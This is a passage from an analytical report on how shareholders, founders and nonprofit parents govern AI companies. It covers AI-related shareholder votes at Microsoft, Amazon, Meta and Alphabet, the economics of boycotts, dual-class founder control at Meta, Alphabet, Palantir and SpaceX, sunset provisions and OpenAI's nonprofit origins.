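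State rules might look like those in Texas. Its Senate Bill 1057, in force since September 2025, lets companies with their main office in Texas, and some that list on a Texas exchange, amend their governing documents to restrict shareholder proposals (Fenwick's *Texas Adopts Law Permitting Limits on Shareholder Proposals* (2025)). To submit a proposal, an investor must then hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less, for six months. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion, so the $1 million threshold applies, which is 500 times the smallest holding the federal rule accepts.

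Investors may pool their holdings to reach $1 million, and the Texas Legislature presented this option as a protection for small shareholders. But investors must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes, according to Haynes Boone's *Texas Adopts Additional Amendments*. Union pension funds could easily meet the $1 million threshold, so the cost of contacting so many voters may deter them more. SpaceX can use the law because it has its headquarters in Texas.

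A company can also choose to keep the old system. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). According to Mr. CorpGov (2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*), Microsoft did so to settle a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, without a vote.

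### AI proposals at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon are the best American test of shareholder voting on AI because neither has a founder who controls most of the votes. The table shows the main AI-related proposals at their meetings from 2024 to 2026. The Microsoft figures come from its *Form 8-K* (2024) and its 2025 results. The two Amazon figures marked with an asterisk come from *Amazon 2025 Shareholder Proposals* (2025) by ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors. These two figures are higher than the official percentages because they exclude the founders' shares.

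| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of improperly using outside data to develop AI | 36.2% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | 18.7% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 9.7% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on the risks of improperly using outside data to develop AI | 13.4% |
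| Microsoft, December 2025 | Assessment of whether its checks stop customers misusing AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on the risks of censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Report on whether its technology contracts contribute to human rights violations | 16.8% |
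| Amazon, May 2025 | Independent assessment of the board's oversight of AI's human rights risks | 11.8%* |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Report on the risks of improperly using data in AI | 10.8% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Explanation of how it will meet its climate commitments as AI data centres use more energy | 23.2%* |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Further reporting on data centres and climate commitments | Rejected |
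| Amazon, May 2026 | Report on sales of AI and cloud services that conflict with its responsible-AI policies | Excluded, so no vote |

None of these proposals asked the company to delay a model or meet a particular safety standard before release. A request that specific would risk exclusion from the ballot as micromanagement, so sponsors tend to ask for reports. Even a majority vote would therefore have produced only a report, and investors would have needed another way to make the company act on it.

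Support can also change quickly. Support among Microsoft's investors for the proposal on outside data fell from 36% in 2024 to 13% a year later. The two proposals, listed in the database of the investor network PRI as *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, asked for almost the same yearly report. Microsoft's own disclosures may have satisfied some investors, or large funds may have become less willing to support such proposals. The vote totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

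Microsoft's board opposed all six outside proposals in 2024, saying it already had programmes and safeguards in each area, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. It also opposed all six in 2025. The human rights proposal did better than most first attempts, with support from Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. But GeekWire notes that Microsoft had cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services in September, after newspaper reporting. The vote came later, so it cannot have caused that decision.

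Microsoft shareholders will vote on a similar human rights proposal on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, nearly four times as much as the sponsors of the 2025 version, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Their stake is still less than one ten-thousandth of the company, so the result depends on large institutions.

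Amazon's investors had less to vote on in 2026. By February the company had moved to exclude at least seven proposals from sponsors on both the left and the right. In one, the American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked for a report on whether Amazon's work for Israel's military and the US Department of Homeland Security complied with its responsible AI policies. Amazon argued that the group had raised the same subject before and had won only 16.8% of the vote in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).

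Because 16.8% is above the threshold for a second attempt, Amazon must have been relying on the 25% threshold for a third. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, owns over 9% of the shares. If all shareholders had voted and Bezos had voted against the proposal, it would have needed more than 27% of the remaining votes to return to the ballot.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reports that five investor groups responded to the exclusions by campaigning against four Amazon directors. One of the groups was SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds. Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* (2026) reports that all the directors won majorities in May and every shareholder proposal failed. Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* (2026) lists four proposals on the ballot, and only the one on data centres directly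 concerned the effects of AI. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists a fifth, for a council to give workers a say on AI. Its sponsors probably presented it themselves at the meeting, and the SEC's plan would make it easier for managers to cast other shareholders' votes against such a proposal.

### Private talks and contested elections

Investors also press companies in private. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) provides the best evidence on how often this works, using the records of one large asset manager. Between 1999 and 2009, the manager made 2,152 attempts to change environmental, social or governance practices at 613 American listed companies, and 18% of the attempts succeeded. Companies were more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation and could afford the change.

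In the year after investors first contacted a company, its share price rose about 7% more than expected if their attempt to change it succeeded, and showed no unusual movement if the attempt failed. The talks may have improved the companies, but managers may also have agreed mainly to requests that would have raised profits anyway. An AI company can publish a policy cheaply but loses revenue when it holds back a finished model, so the 18% success rate of these attempts probably overstates investors' chances of winning a long delay.

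The strongest case for voting is ExxonMobil's 2021 board election. Engine No. 1, a new investment fund with about 0.02% of the oil company's shares, nominated four candidates for the twelve-member board. It argued that Exxon had wasted money on poor projects and had no credible plan for a fall in oil demand. Exxon had lost $22 billion the year before, which made shareholders more willing to listen. Three of the four candidates won seats. Large pension funds supported the campaign, and BlackRock voted for three of the candidates and Vanguard for two.

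The result was binding, so Exxon's managers had to work with directors they had opposed. In early 2022 the company set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 from its own operations, but not from the fuel it sells. Engine No. 1 had won three of the twelve board seats, but this did not turn Exxon away from oil. In 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, an American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

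A similar campaign is possible at Microsoft or Amazon. Since 2022, SEC rules have required a single voting form that lists both sides' candidates, so an investor can vote to replace one or two directors without rejecting the whole board. The plan to abolish Rule 14a-8 would leave this system in place. Campaigners would need support from funds that care mainly about returns, and would probably have to show that a serious AI accident would threaten the company's value. An investor who thought Microsoft was releasing models too slowly could also run such a campaign.

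### Why a boycott raises the cost of capital only slightly

A boycott can raise a company's cost of capital, which is the return investors expect in exchange for their money. When some investors sell the company's shares, others have to hold more of them. The buyers then have more money at risk in one company, so they buy only at a lower price, which gives them a higher expected return. The company then has to give up slightly more ownership for each dollar it raises.

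A boycott raises a company's cost of capital only slightly because other investors can buy the boycotted shares. When boycotters move their money into similar companies, these investors can sell them shares in those companies and buy the boycotted ones. The more closely the boycotted shares move with the rest of the market, the less extra risk this swap creates. If they moved in exact proportion to the market, the boycott would not affect the cost of capital.

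Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). In simplified notation, their formula is:

Increase in required return = (P ÷ m²) × w × s² × (1 − c²) × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the boycotters' share of all invested wealth, and w is the company's share of the market's total value. Volatility, measured as the standard deviation of yearly returns, is s for the company's shares and m for the whole market. The correlation between the company's returns and those of the rest of the market is c, and P is the extra yearly return investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset.

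Suppose investors with 10% of all wealth boycott an AI company that makes up 3% of the market. The company's shares have a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.6 with other shares. The market's volatility is 20%, and investors demand an extra 6% return for holding shares.

- P ÷ m² is 0.06 ÷ 0.04, or 1.5.
- s² × (1 − c²) is 0.16 × 0.64, or 0.1024.
- b ÷ (1 − b) is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.111.
- The increase is 1.5 × 0.03 × 0.1024 × 0.111, or about 0.0005.

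The boycott would raise Anthropic's cost of capital by about 0.05 percentage points, or roughly $42 million a year on the $81.3 billion it raised in its share offering. This would lower the share price slightly and would hardly matter to a company with at least $750 billion of computing commitments. If investors with half of all wealth joined the boycott, the last term in the formula would rise from 0.111 to 1, and the increase in the cost of capital would reach about 0.46 percentage points.

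Berk and van Binsbergen use data on ethical investing in the United States to estimate that it changes companies' cost of capital by less than one hundredth of a percentage point. They also detected no change when companies entered or left an index of socially responsible firms. They calculate that a boycott would need to include more than 80% of investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

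Some evidence points to larger effects. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned roughly 3% a year more than comparable shares, which is consistent with many investors avoiding them. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) instead attributes the extra return to such companies' tendency to be unusually profitable and to invest cautiously. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) finds that investors adjust their holdings less readily than standard models assume, so large flows of money move prices more. The formula may therefore understate the effect of a very large boycott, but few boycotts move that much money.

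A higher cost of capital might not make a company safer. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), Hartzmark and Shue found that polluting firms tended to pollute more when their financing costs rose. A company short of money may cut work that does not bring in revenue soon, which at an AI developer could include safety testing.

The formula applies best to listed companies, because anyone can buy the shares a boycotter sells. A private company may struggle to replace an investor who backs out of leading a funding round worth tens of billions of dollars.

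### When voting does more good than selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compare voting and selling in *Exit versus Voice*. In their model, a company can prevent harm to the public at some cost to its owners. Investors care mainly about their own money, but many give at least a little weight to how their choices affect other people.

Suppose a company could prevent $10 billion of harm by spending $2 billion. A shareholder who owns one millionth of the company would lose $2,000 if it spent the money, while everyone else together would gain about $8 billion. If the shareholder values a dollar to others at only one cent, that gain counts as $80 million, far more than the $2,000 loss, so the shareholder would vote for prevention. A majority of such shareholders would choose prevention whenever it cost less than the harm.

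Selling works less well in the model, because the company would act only if investors' selling reduced its value by more than the $2 billion cost of prevention. As the price falls, investors who care little about the harm buy the shares. Even someone who cares somewhat may keep their shares, since one person's sale hardly affects the price. Selling leads to the best outcome only if everyone cares a good deal about other people. It can do more than voting if most investors are purely selfish, because they would vote against prevention, while a minority of sellers could still lower the price a little.

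The case for voting depends on the result binding the company and on each shareholder voting as if their vote would decide the outcome. Most shareholders must also own small stakes, give some weight to other people's interests, and know roughly how large the harm is and what preventing it would cost.

Votes on AI meet few of these conditions. The proposals at Microsoft and Amazon were advisory, and investors do not know how much harm another month of testing would prevent. Two equally generous shareholders could also vote differently if one feared an accident and the other expected the model to speed up medical research.

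Most people who own shares through a fund do not vote those shares. BlackRock, Fidelity, State Street and Vanguard together hold more than 21% of Amazon, according to Grogan-Fenn, and their managers mostly decide how to vote. In its 2024 season, Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies, though some of its customers would probably have supported a few of them.

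### The share offerings of 2026

Anthropic's offering tested whether investors would refuse to buy. SOC Investment Group, which had opposed Amazon's directors, urged Morgan Stanley, one of the banks handling the sale, to postpone it. On 10 November 2026, SOC sent prospective investors a second letter urging caution. The sale went ahead nine days later. The letters may have kept some investors away, but the jump in the share price that day shows that others wanted far more shares than were available.

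Berk and van Binsbergen's model predicts this outcome for a small boycott. A much larger group might have lowered the price or delayed the sale, but SOC's campaign faced the usual difficulty that each investor who refuses to buy leaves more shares for someone else.

Investors who want less caution can also put pressure on the share price. When Anthropic filed its draft prospectus in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might value the company less because it is a public benefit corporation. The same formula applies to them. If they stay away because they dislike the company's mission, others can buy the shares, and Anthropic can keep the mission at a small cost.

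Index funds make a boycott even harder. These funds copy a published list of companies, so they must buy any company added to it, whatever their managers think of its price or safety record. New companies used to wait months to join some of the main indices. Under a fast-entry rule that Nasdaq introduced in 2026, a newly listed company can join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days if it is large enough to rank among the top 40.

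Suppose index funds normally own 20% of the shares available for trading in each large company. If they bought the same proportion of the shares Anthropic sold, they would need to buy about $16 billion worth at the offering price. Investors who wanted to sell for ethical reasons would have a large group of buyers who could not refuse. The funds' purchases might even raise the price for a time, especially if the founders and early investors kept most of the other shares.

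A saver whose pension is in a fund that tracks an index including Anthropic or SpaceX becomes a part-owner of that company without choosing it. The fund cannot sell while the company stays in the index, so it can object only by voting or by talking to managers. At both companies, public shareholders together lack the votes to choose most of the board.

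## What changes when founders hold most of the votes?

A founder with most of the votes can refuse investors whether they want a model released sooner or tested more. Shares with extra votes let a founder do this while owning a small part of the company. At Meta and Alphabet in 2026, the founders' votes defeated proposals for one vote per share that most other investors appear to have supported. The AI proposals on the same ballots would probably have failed even without the founders' votes.

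### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of a company's shares. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes, and everyone else's carry one. The founder's share of the votes is:

10x ÷ (10x + 1 − x)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder with 5% of the shares has 34% of the votes, and one with 20% has 71%. A founder with a fraction x of the shares has half the votes when 10x = 1 − x, so x is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. Giving the founder's shares twenty votes each would lower that threshold to one twenty-first, or about 4.8%.

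Zuckerberg controlled 342 million of Meta's 2.54 billion shares in April 2026, or 13.5%, according to Meta (2026). The formula converts this to 60.9% of the votes. The true figure was 60.8%, because a few of the shares he controlled carry only one vote.

Meta's ten-vote shares normally become one-vote shares when their owner sells them, so Zuckerberg loses votes by selling. But he could sell about 111 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before falling to half of the votes. At the share price on the last day of 2025, that would raise about $73 billion.

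Alphabet's founders can keep control with an even smaller stake, because 45% of the company's shares carry no votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) calculates from the company's filings that the ten-vote Class B shares make up 6.9% of all shares and carry 58.9% of the votes. Page and Brin own about nine-tenths of Class B, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet also pays its staff in non-voting shares, so it can issue more of them each year without reducing the founders' share of the votes. In June 2026, shareholders approved another 200 million non-voting shares for staff.

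### What other investors wanted

When a founder holds most of the votes, the published result mostly reflects the founder's opinion, so finding out what other investors wanted requires subtracting the founder's votes. In May 2026, a proposal at Meta for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data in AI won 10.2% of the votes cast. Because the board opposed the proposal, the calculation for Meta assumes that Zuckerberg cast all 3.42 billion of his votes against it.

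- Shareholders cast about 4.95 billion votes, so 10.2% was about 505 million votes in favour.
- Without Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion, other investors cast about 1.53 billion votes.
- Dividing 505 million by 1.53 billion gives support of about 33%.

The governance newsletter corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, used the same method and got 32.9%. Dividing 10.2% by 39.2%, the share of all votes that Zuckerberg does not hold, is quicker but gives only 26% because it assumes that everyone voted. Many other shareholders did not, so Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes counted.

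The table shows reported and estimated support for several proposals in 2026. The Meta estimates come from corpgov, and the Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

| Proposal | Reported support | Estimated support without insiders' votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: report on the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
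| Meta: report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Meta: one vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Alphabet: report on the use of data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The Alphabet estimates are less certain because they assume that every Class B share voted with the board, including shares held by people other than Page and Brin. If only the two founders' votes are removed, support is about 31% for the report on AI data and 79% for one vote per share. Under both estimates, outside investors supported equal votes and opposed the AI report.

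Founder control therefore blocked a change in who holds power, but it probably did not block any of these AI measures. Outside support for the two proposed reports on AI data was higher than the 13% that a similar proposal won at Microsoft in 2025, and close to the 36% it won there in 2024. These estimates cannot show exactly how investors would vote if Zuckerberg did not hold a majority of Meta's votes, because sponsors have little reason to campaign hard for a proposal that cannot pass, and large funds have little reason to study it.

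The child safety proposal asked for a report on whether Meta could tie part of its senior executives' pay to child safety, according to Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026). This would have given the other executives a reason to improve child safety, but it would hardly have affected Zuckerberg, who controls the company and takes a salary of $1, with no bonus or new shares.

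A founder's votes can also keep a director in place. John Elkann won re-election to Meta's board with 82.7% of the vote, but by corpgov's calculation he had only about 45% without Zuckerberg's votes. Elkann had attended at least 70% of meetings in 2025, short of the 75% that investors usually expect.

All of this requires estimates because Meta does not publish vote results by share class. Another proposal asked it to start doing so in 2027, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The proposal won 20.1% of the vote, or about 65% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

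Investors may sometimes influence a founder-controlled company without winning a vote. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, and its board cited the committee when it opposed the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee's creation as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company. The timing makes that possible, but Alphabet may have had other reasons for creating the committee, which met only once in 2025.

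### How Palantir's founders can sell shares and keep their votes

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, has weakened the link between owning shares and having votes even further. Its founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel, have a class of stock, Class F, with a variable number of votes. According to Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock*, Class F normally receives the number of votes needed to bring the founders' total to 49.999999% of the vote.

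Suppose other shareholders have 1,000 votes and the founders' ordinary shares carry 200. Class F then gets just under 800 votes, so the founders have almost half of the roughly 2,000 total. If the founders sell shares carrying 100 votes, the other shareholders have 1,100 and the founders' ordinary shares carry 100. Class F now gets just under 1,000 votes, and the founders still have almost half. At Meta, the founder would have lost votes by making the same sale.

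Palantir's arrangement lasts as long as its founders together keep at least 100 million shares, about 4% of the company. They had about 502 million in August 2020, so they could sell four-fifths of those without losing any voting power. They also keep their votes if they resign or the board fires them. A committee of four independent directors agreed to the arrangement before Palantir listed in 2020, according to a filing in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

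When at least two founders agree, the whole block votes as they do. If no two agree, the block withholds its votes in elections and generally counts against other proposals. Thiel can separately vote some shares he has kept out of the block. Just under half of the votes is normally enough for control, since the founders need only a little support from other shareholders. Selling the company generally requires 55% of all votes, so some other shareholders would have to agree. Anthropic's founder share goes further than Class F, because its 50.1% of the general vote does not depend on how much stock the founders own.

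### What SpaceX adds to Musk's votes

Musk holds 82.3% of the votes at SpaceX and is also protected by a rule that only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. He owns most of the Class B shares. Before the offering, the overseers of several public pension funds pointed out in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that Musk could therefore lose these jobs only by voting against himself.

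Class B holders elect most of the directors in a separate vote, so the 9.1% threshold is irrelevant to control of the board. If Musk sold most of the Class B shares, they would usually convert to shares with one vote each, and whoever held most of the remaining Class B would choose the majority of directors. SpaceX's *S-1/A* warns investors that control could pass to another holder or group in this way. Shares keep their ten votes each in some transfers within a family, so an heir could also inherit control.

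SpaceX has adopted the Texas limits on shareholder proposals in a form that is very hard to meet. According to its prospectus, shareholders must hold 3% of the voting shares to make a proposal, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. The prospectus does not mention the statute's $1 million alternative. Shareholders making a proposal must also solicit the holders of 67% of the votes, which they can't do without soliciting Musk, because everyone else combined has less than 18%. The rules do not apply to director nominations, but public shareholders don't have the votes to elect a director.

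The same 3% threshold applies to derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. These suits matter for safety because they are the usual way for investors to challenge directors who ignored a serious danger to the company. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

An investor who did reach 3% would still face a strong legal presumption in the directors' favour. Suppose SpaceX's directors approved the release of a new Grok model without reading a worrying test report. The investor would have to prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers, so even extreme carelessness would not be enough.

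SpaceX's arbitration clause applies only if another court makes a final decision not to send a shareholder's case to the Texas Business Court. SpaceX has named two further courts in case a judge rejects arbitration too. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury. Federal law reserves some securities claims for federal courts, and SpaceX admits that its attempt to move them to a state court is untested. It also warns that a small investor's costs could exceed the money at stake. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new* (2026) ranks the system among the most comprehensive that any large newly listed company has adopted.

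As a controlled company, SpaceX also does not need fully independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay, and it plans to use such exemptions. Meta and Alphabet do not have SpaceX's limits on shareholder proposals, so their investors could at least put proposals about AI to a vote.

### How dual-class companies perform

Most research on dual-class companies is about whether they are good for shareholders. For *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a list of such companies in the United States from 1995 to 2002, when they made up about 6% of listed firms. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Because the two percentages varied between companies, the economists could estimate the effect of each separately.

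Researchers measured a company's value by comparing the market price of its shares and debts with the book value of its assets. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake and less when insiders had more votes. This fits the idea that founders take better care of a company when they own more of it and worse care when nobody can replace them.

Founders choose whether to issue dual-class shares. A founder who expects trouble with investors may be more likely to want extra votes, and that trouble could lower the company's value whatever the voting structure. The study therefore used facts that help predict dual-class status but should not directly affect later value, such as whether the company had a person's name when it went public. The resulting estimates were similar but less precise, so the evidence for a causal effect is weaker than the evidence for a correlation.

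The effect also seems to change as companies age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones from 1980 to 2015. Dual-class companies were worth more on average when they went public. This advantage had disappeared roughly six to nine years later, and older dual-class companies tended to be worth less than their counterparts. Matching similar companies cannot account for everything investors knew about a founder, but the change over time is harder to explain by fixed differences between companies.

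Newer figures from Jay Ritter look better for founders. According to Lichtenberg, Ritter found that in data going back to 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks in the three years after going public, while single-class technology companies trailed by 2.4 points. Dual-class shares have also become common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had them.

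These results are compatible with the ageing effect, because the three-year period ends well before the advantage disappears. The comparison also probably overstates the benefit of extra votes, because investors accept them most readily from founders whose companies look exceptional, and a few enormous successes can pull up an average. Meta has been listed since 2012 and Google since 2004, so both are past the age at which the average advantage had disappeared, while SpaceX is in its first year as a listed company.

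None of these studies measures harm to the public. If a founder gave up $5 billion of profit to make a model safer, the company's value might fall, and the decision would look like poor governance in the data. The research is better evidence about whether founders waste investors' money than about whether they release dangerous products.

### Refusing investors who want speed

The case for founder control is strongest when investors are impatient. *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* (The Next Web, September 2026) summarised the usual defence that extra votes let leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price. A founder who thinks a model needs three more months of testing can accept the lost revenue without fearing a campaign to replace the board.

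Meta provides a real example, though the dispute was over spending. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital urged Zuckerberg in a public letter to cut staff and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. An investment of $100 in Meta shares at the end of 2020 was worth $44 two years later. At a company without a controlling founder, the letter could have led to a contested board election. Meta did dismiss 11,000 employees that November, but it kept spending far more than $5 billion a year on virtual reality.

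By the end of 2025 the same $100 had become $243, while $100 in the group of companies that Meta uses for comparison had become $445. Zuckerberg's supporters could treat Meta's gain as proof that he was right to resist, but investors might have done better with different management. The episode shows that a founder with most of the votes can withstand a large fall in the share price but may still make some concessions.

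Founders also bear only part of the cost of caution. If a delay reduced Meta's value by $10 billion, Zuckerberg's stake would lose about $1.35 billion and other shareholders would lose the remaining $8.65 billion. A founder who cares about safety can therefore spend heavily on it, mostly with other people's money. This could be an advantage for anyone worried mainly about dangerous AI, although the other shareholders might reasonably object.

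### When nobody can remove the founder

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, argue that a controlling founder's incentives get worse as the founder's economic stake shrinks. A founder with 5% of the shares loses only five cents for every dollar a bad decision destroys. The founder still gains if the decision brings private benefits worth more than that loss, such as a larger business empire or a favourable deal for another company the founder owns.

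Building the most powerful AI before a rival could be a private benefit of this kind. Suppose a rushed release had an expected cost to the company of $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. A founder who owned 5% of the company would bear $500 million of that, and might think winning the race was worth it. Harm to people outside the company would not enter this calculation unless the founder cared about them or expected the company to pay for it.

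Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the governing documents of large dual-class companies and found that about four in five would let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the shares, and almost a third with less than 5%. Many controllers still own more than that, so the figures show how far they could reduce their stakes in future without losing control.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it goes public, but is less likely to be the best twenty or forty years later. Its main example is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS at 93, during a court fight over his mental capacity. AI changes much faster than television, so a founder's judgement could go out of date sooner at an AI company.

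Microsoft's shareholders could replace the directors after a serious accident, and the new board could dismiss the chief executive. Meta's board has the legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the board. Regulators, courts, customers and staff can still put pressure on a controlling founder, but without help from a shareholder vote.

Founder control makes a company's safety depend much more on one or a few people. Whether this is better than investor control depends on who the founders are and what investors would demand if they had control. Shareholder votes at Meta and Alphabet suggest most investors would not have demanded much more attention to AI risks.

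### Do time limits on extra votes help?

A common compromise, called a sunset, gives founders extra votes for a limited time. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), which asked Meta's shareholders to support equal voting, blames the current structure for repeated governance failures. The proposal recommended phasing out the extra votes within seven years or another period the board could justify, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The proposal at Alphabet also suggested seven years.

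Cremers and colleagues found that the advantage of dual-class companies disappears at roughly seven years. *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018), by Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, provides more direct evidence on whether founders' extra votes should expire. Jackson's staff studied 157 dual-class companies that had gone public over the previous 15 years, 71 of which had a time limit on the extra votes. The two groups had similar values soon after listing, but at least seven years after listing, the companies with permanent extra votes were worth significantly less than those with a limit. The limit may not have caused the whole difference, because founders who accept one may also treat investors better in other ways.

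A fixed expiry date for a founder's extra votes can also come at a bad time. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, argue that no single number of years suits every company, and prefer limits tied to events such as the founder's death or departure. If SpaceX had adopted a seven-year limit when it listed, Musk would have kept his extra votes until 2033, and the limit would give no protection against a reckless decision before then. If he were resisting pressure to release a dangerous model in 2033, the limit would remove his extra votes just when they were useful.

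Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a more flexible version, in which the extra votes end after a period such as ten or fifteen years unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. A founder with a good record could stay in control. But investors would probably judge that record mainly by their returns, so a founder approaching the vote would have a reason to raise the share price, perhaps by releasing products sooner.

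A limit based on ownership would address the small-stake problem more directly. Extra votes could end when the founder's holding fell below, say, 10% of all shares. Zuckerberg would pass that test today with 13.5%, but he would lose the extra votes if he sold much more than a quarter of his holding. Palantir's threshold of 100 million shares works similarly but is much less demanding.

Ending a founder's voting control is difficult in practice because a founder who already has a majority of the votes must agree to give it up. Outside investors overwhelmingly supported the change at Meta and Alphabet, but it failed at both. Investors have more leverage before a company lists, when the founders need their money, but they bought SpaceX's shares without a time limit on that control.

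Stock exchanges and index companies could require a time limit on unequal voting rights. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to make newly listed companies end unequal voting rights within seven years, but neither adopted the rule. S&P Dow Jones Indices had gone further in 2017 by barring new dual-class companies from the S&P 500, but it dropped the ban in 2023. The two exchanges compete for large listings, so either would risk losing companies like SpaceX if it acted alone.

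## Can a nonprofit parent hold an AI company to its mission?

A nonprofit parent exists to protect a written purpose, whoever runs the company, whereas a founder with most of the votes can protect safety work from investors only for as long as the founder wants to. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer with a nonprofit parent. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, but it had to reinstate him within days. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have since secured specific powers over safety for the nonprofit, which has twice formally asked for models to be delayed. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and outsiders can see little of what the nonprofit does.

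### Why people might trust a nonprofit

A nonprofit can earn a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control the organization. The law professor Henry Hansmann called this rule the "nondistribution constraint" in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), and used it to explain why people trust charities with money they cannot trace. Someone who gives $100 for famine relief abroad never sees the food arrive. The owner of a for-profit relief company could deliver $60 worth of food and keep the other $40. A charity's managers may draw a reasonable salary but cannot lawfully keep that $40, so they have less reason to cheat.

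The public is in a similar position with AI, because people outside a company cannot check whether it tested a model properly. They might reasonably trust a developer more if the people in control gained nothing by skipping tests. But the constraint removes only one motive, and directors of a nonprofit may still want to beat a rival or avoid a fight with colleagues. The constraint also applies only to the nonprofit itself, so investors in a business it owns can still take profits. However, Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power* explains that these investors typically get no say over the board.

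A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to do so. American states rely mostly on their attorneys general to enforce that purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and that state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises the nonprofit because it operates and holds assets there.

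Attorneys general are usually elected politicians with many other duties. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, opens with several paragraphs about jobs and growth. Its first term keeps the company's headquarters in California, and the safety terms come later. An attorney general can also judge more easily whether a charity has sold an asset for too little than whether a model needs another month of testing.

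### From research charity to capped profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Its backers pledged $1 billion but gave much less. Musk contributed $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

OpenAI could not pay for the computing its researchers wanted with donations, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with a limit on investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the new arm, and investors could not vote on who sat on the board. In its operating agreement, the company advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

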